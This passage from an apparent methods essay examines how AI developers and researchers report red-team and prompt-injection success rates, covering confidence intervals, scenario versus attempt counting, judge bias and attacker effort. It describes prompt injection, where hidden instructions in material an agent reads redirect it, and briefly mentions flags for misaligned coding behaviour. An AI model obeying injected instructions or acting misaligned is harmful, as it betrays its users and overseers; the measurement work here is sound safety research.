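One published test comes close to this design. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the model, and Anthropic runs the evaluation eight times per model. Eight runs are few for this purpose, because even if all eight failed at a particular task, the upper limit on the chance of success would still be 31%.

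### What developers publish

The nine developer documents that Kaur reviewed come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the newest dates from May 2025. None of them reports the correlation between responses, and only one result across all nine comes with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

The Claude 2 model card reports that four of 328 prompts were flagged but doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the exact rate of harmful responses. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%.

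The card for Fable 5.1 is more informative. Its main attack tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
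| Coding, first attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Browser use, with extra safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The last column estimates the expected maximum of a yes-or-no campaign of the stated length, which is the first of the four possible targets. The third column can't replace it because the success rate per attempt differs between scenarios. If every coding scenario had a 9.26% success rate per attempt, the first attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all 40 within 200 attempts, but it failed in nine.

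The two coding rows differ only in the attacker, and that change raised the rate sixfold. This fits Kaur's argument that a harm rate depends on the model, attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method together. Both attackers had trained on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, and the success rates can't be read as estimates for ordinary deployments.

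When no attempt succeeds, a campaign can report an upper limit on the success rate, but the limit depends on whether attempts or scenarios are treated as independent. For browser use with extra safeguards, the limit is 0.27% if all 1,100 attempts were independent and 2.7% if only the 110 scenarios were.

Percentages based on a small number of scenarios also look more precise than they are. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported that attacks on computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the later card. If the Opus 4.6 tests also used 14 scenarios, the exact 95% confidence interval for 78.6% runs from 49% to 95%.

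The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) worked with the security company Gray Swan and model developers on a benchmark of 37 scenarios. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15. Five successes in 7,124 runs give an exact confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.16% for the single-run success rate, or a wider one if runs of the same attack tend to have the same outcome. These figures estimate the expected maximum for campaigns of up to 15 attempts drawn from this list, but extending them to 100 attempts requires an assumption about how success rates vary.

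Intervals are missing where they would be most useful. Anthropic tested models on 300 election-related requests that they should have refused, and it reports a harmless rate of 100% for several of them with no margin of error, although zero failures in 300 requests leave an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. For another model, it reports 99.67%, plus or minus 0.66 points, which puts the upper end above 100%. That rate matches one failure in 300, for which the exact interval on the failure rate runs from 0.01% to 1.8%.

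Other results can't be used to estimate any of the four targets. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model. Without the number of flags, a reader can't tell whether the rate fell from one in 50 to one in 100 or from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000.

Independent researchers sometimes follow the plan's rescoring step. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of attempts on 7,826 harmful goals. A panel of three judge models rescored every apparent success, though the judges may share errors.

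### When two success rates can be compared

When a team publishes a success rate, people will probably compare it with another team's. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the two rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its own quantity.

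To define what it is measuring, a team has to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals it samples from, and what the attacker knows and can do. It also has to say how it combines attempts, because success on one try and success at least once in 392 tries are different quantities.

Plain repetition is a useful baseline for the second kind. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods on this model, the best method had a success rate of 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But an attack method that can't beat repetition under the same judge hasn't been shown to add anything.

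The same 160 requests also show how a measurement can be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and concluded that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests may have a high measured success rate without being unsafe.

Judges can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. They also found that published definitions of success rates were often ambiguous, and that correcting a comparison afterwards usually requires detailed logs. A team should therefore keep every prompt, response and score.

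Anthropic's comparison on the 37-scenario benchmark meets some of these requirements. Anthropic gave each model the same number of attempts and left out models that red-teamers had targeted while creating the attacks, because those attacks would have put them at a disadvantage. After 15 attempts, the success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. However, the conditions may have differed, because Fable 5.1 ran with classifiers that passed 23% of requests to older Claude models, while the other developers' public services may or may not have had additional safeguards. The results therefore compare whole systems and may not show which underlying model is more resistant.

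Counting by scenario instead of by attempt can reverse a ranking. In the computer-use test, Fable 5.1 had two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts and Claude Opus 5 had five, so Fable 5.1 looks safer by attempts. But Opus 5 looks safer by scenarios, because all five successful attacks against it came from one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 came from two. Anthropic considers the difference in attempts indistinguishable from noise, and a difference of one scenario out of 14 is no stronger evidence. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) also found that models ranked differently when tested on whole conversations instead of single prompts.

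### Attempts, hours or money

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing attacks that differ greatly in cost. Suppose a program spends one cent per attempt and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, while an expert spends ten dollars per attempt and succeeds once in 50. The expert succeeds 200 times as often per attempt. But a success costs $100 on average with the program and $500 with the expert, so an attacker with limited money would choose the program.

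Hours are a natural unit for expert testing, where one attempt leads to the next. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers did not obtain a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although they obtained four with the help of a weaker model. The first result supports very different limits depending on the unit:

| Unit | 95% upper limit on the chance of success |
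|---|---|
| 6,500 independent requests | 0.05% per request |
| 74 hours with a constant chance of success | 4% per hour |
| One adaptive campaign | 95% per campaign |

The first limit is hard to defend because the testers could learn from each response. The second allows one success every 25 hours, but it assumes that testers neither improve with practice nor run out of ideas. The third needs the fewest assumptions but is almost useless, so there is good reason to repeat the campaign.

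Hours are also an imperfect measure of effort. An expert can do more in an hour than a beginner, and better attack software increases what anyone can do in that time. A total of 74 hours could mean one person working for two weeks or ten people working for a day. Measuring effort in money makes it easier to compare people with programs, but prices change quickly.

Red-team effort is best measured in whatever limits the attacker. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase a real attacker's chance of being detected, so the number of attempts matters most where a service closes suspicious accounts quickly. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately is limited mainly by time and computing costs instead. To estimate a quantile of the harm scores, the team still has to count attempts, because the worst 0.1% is a share of responses and 2,995 attempts don't take a fixed number of hours.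 Reporting attempts, expert hours and computing costs together lets readers use the unit that fits their own threat.
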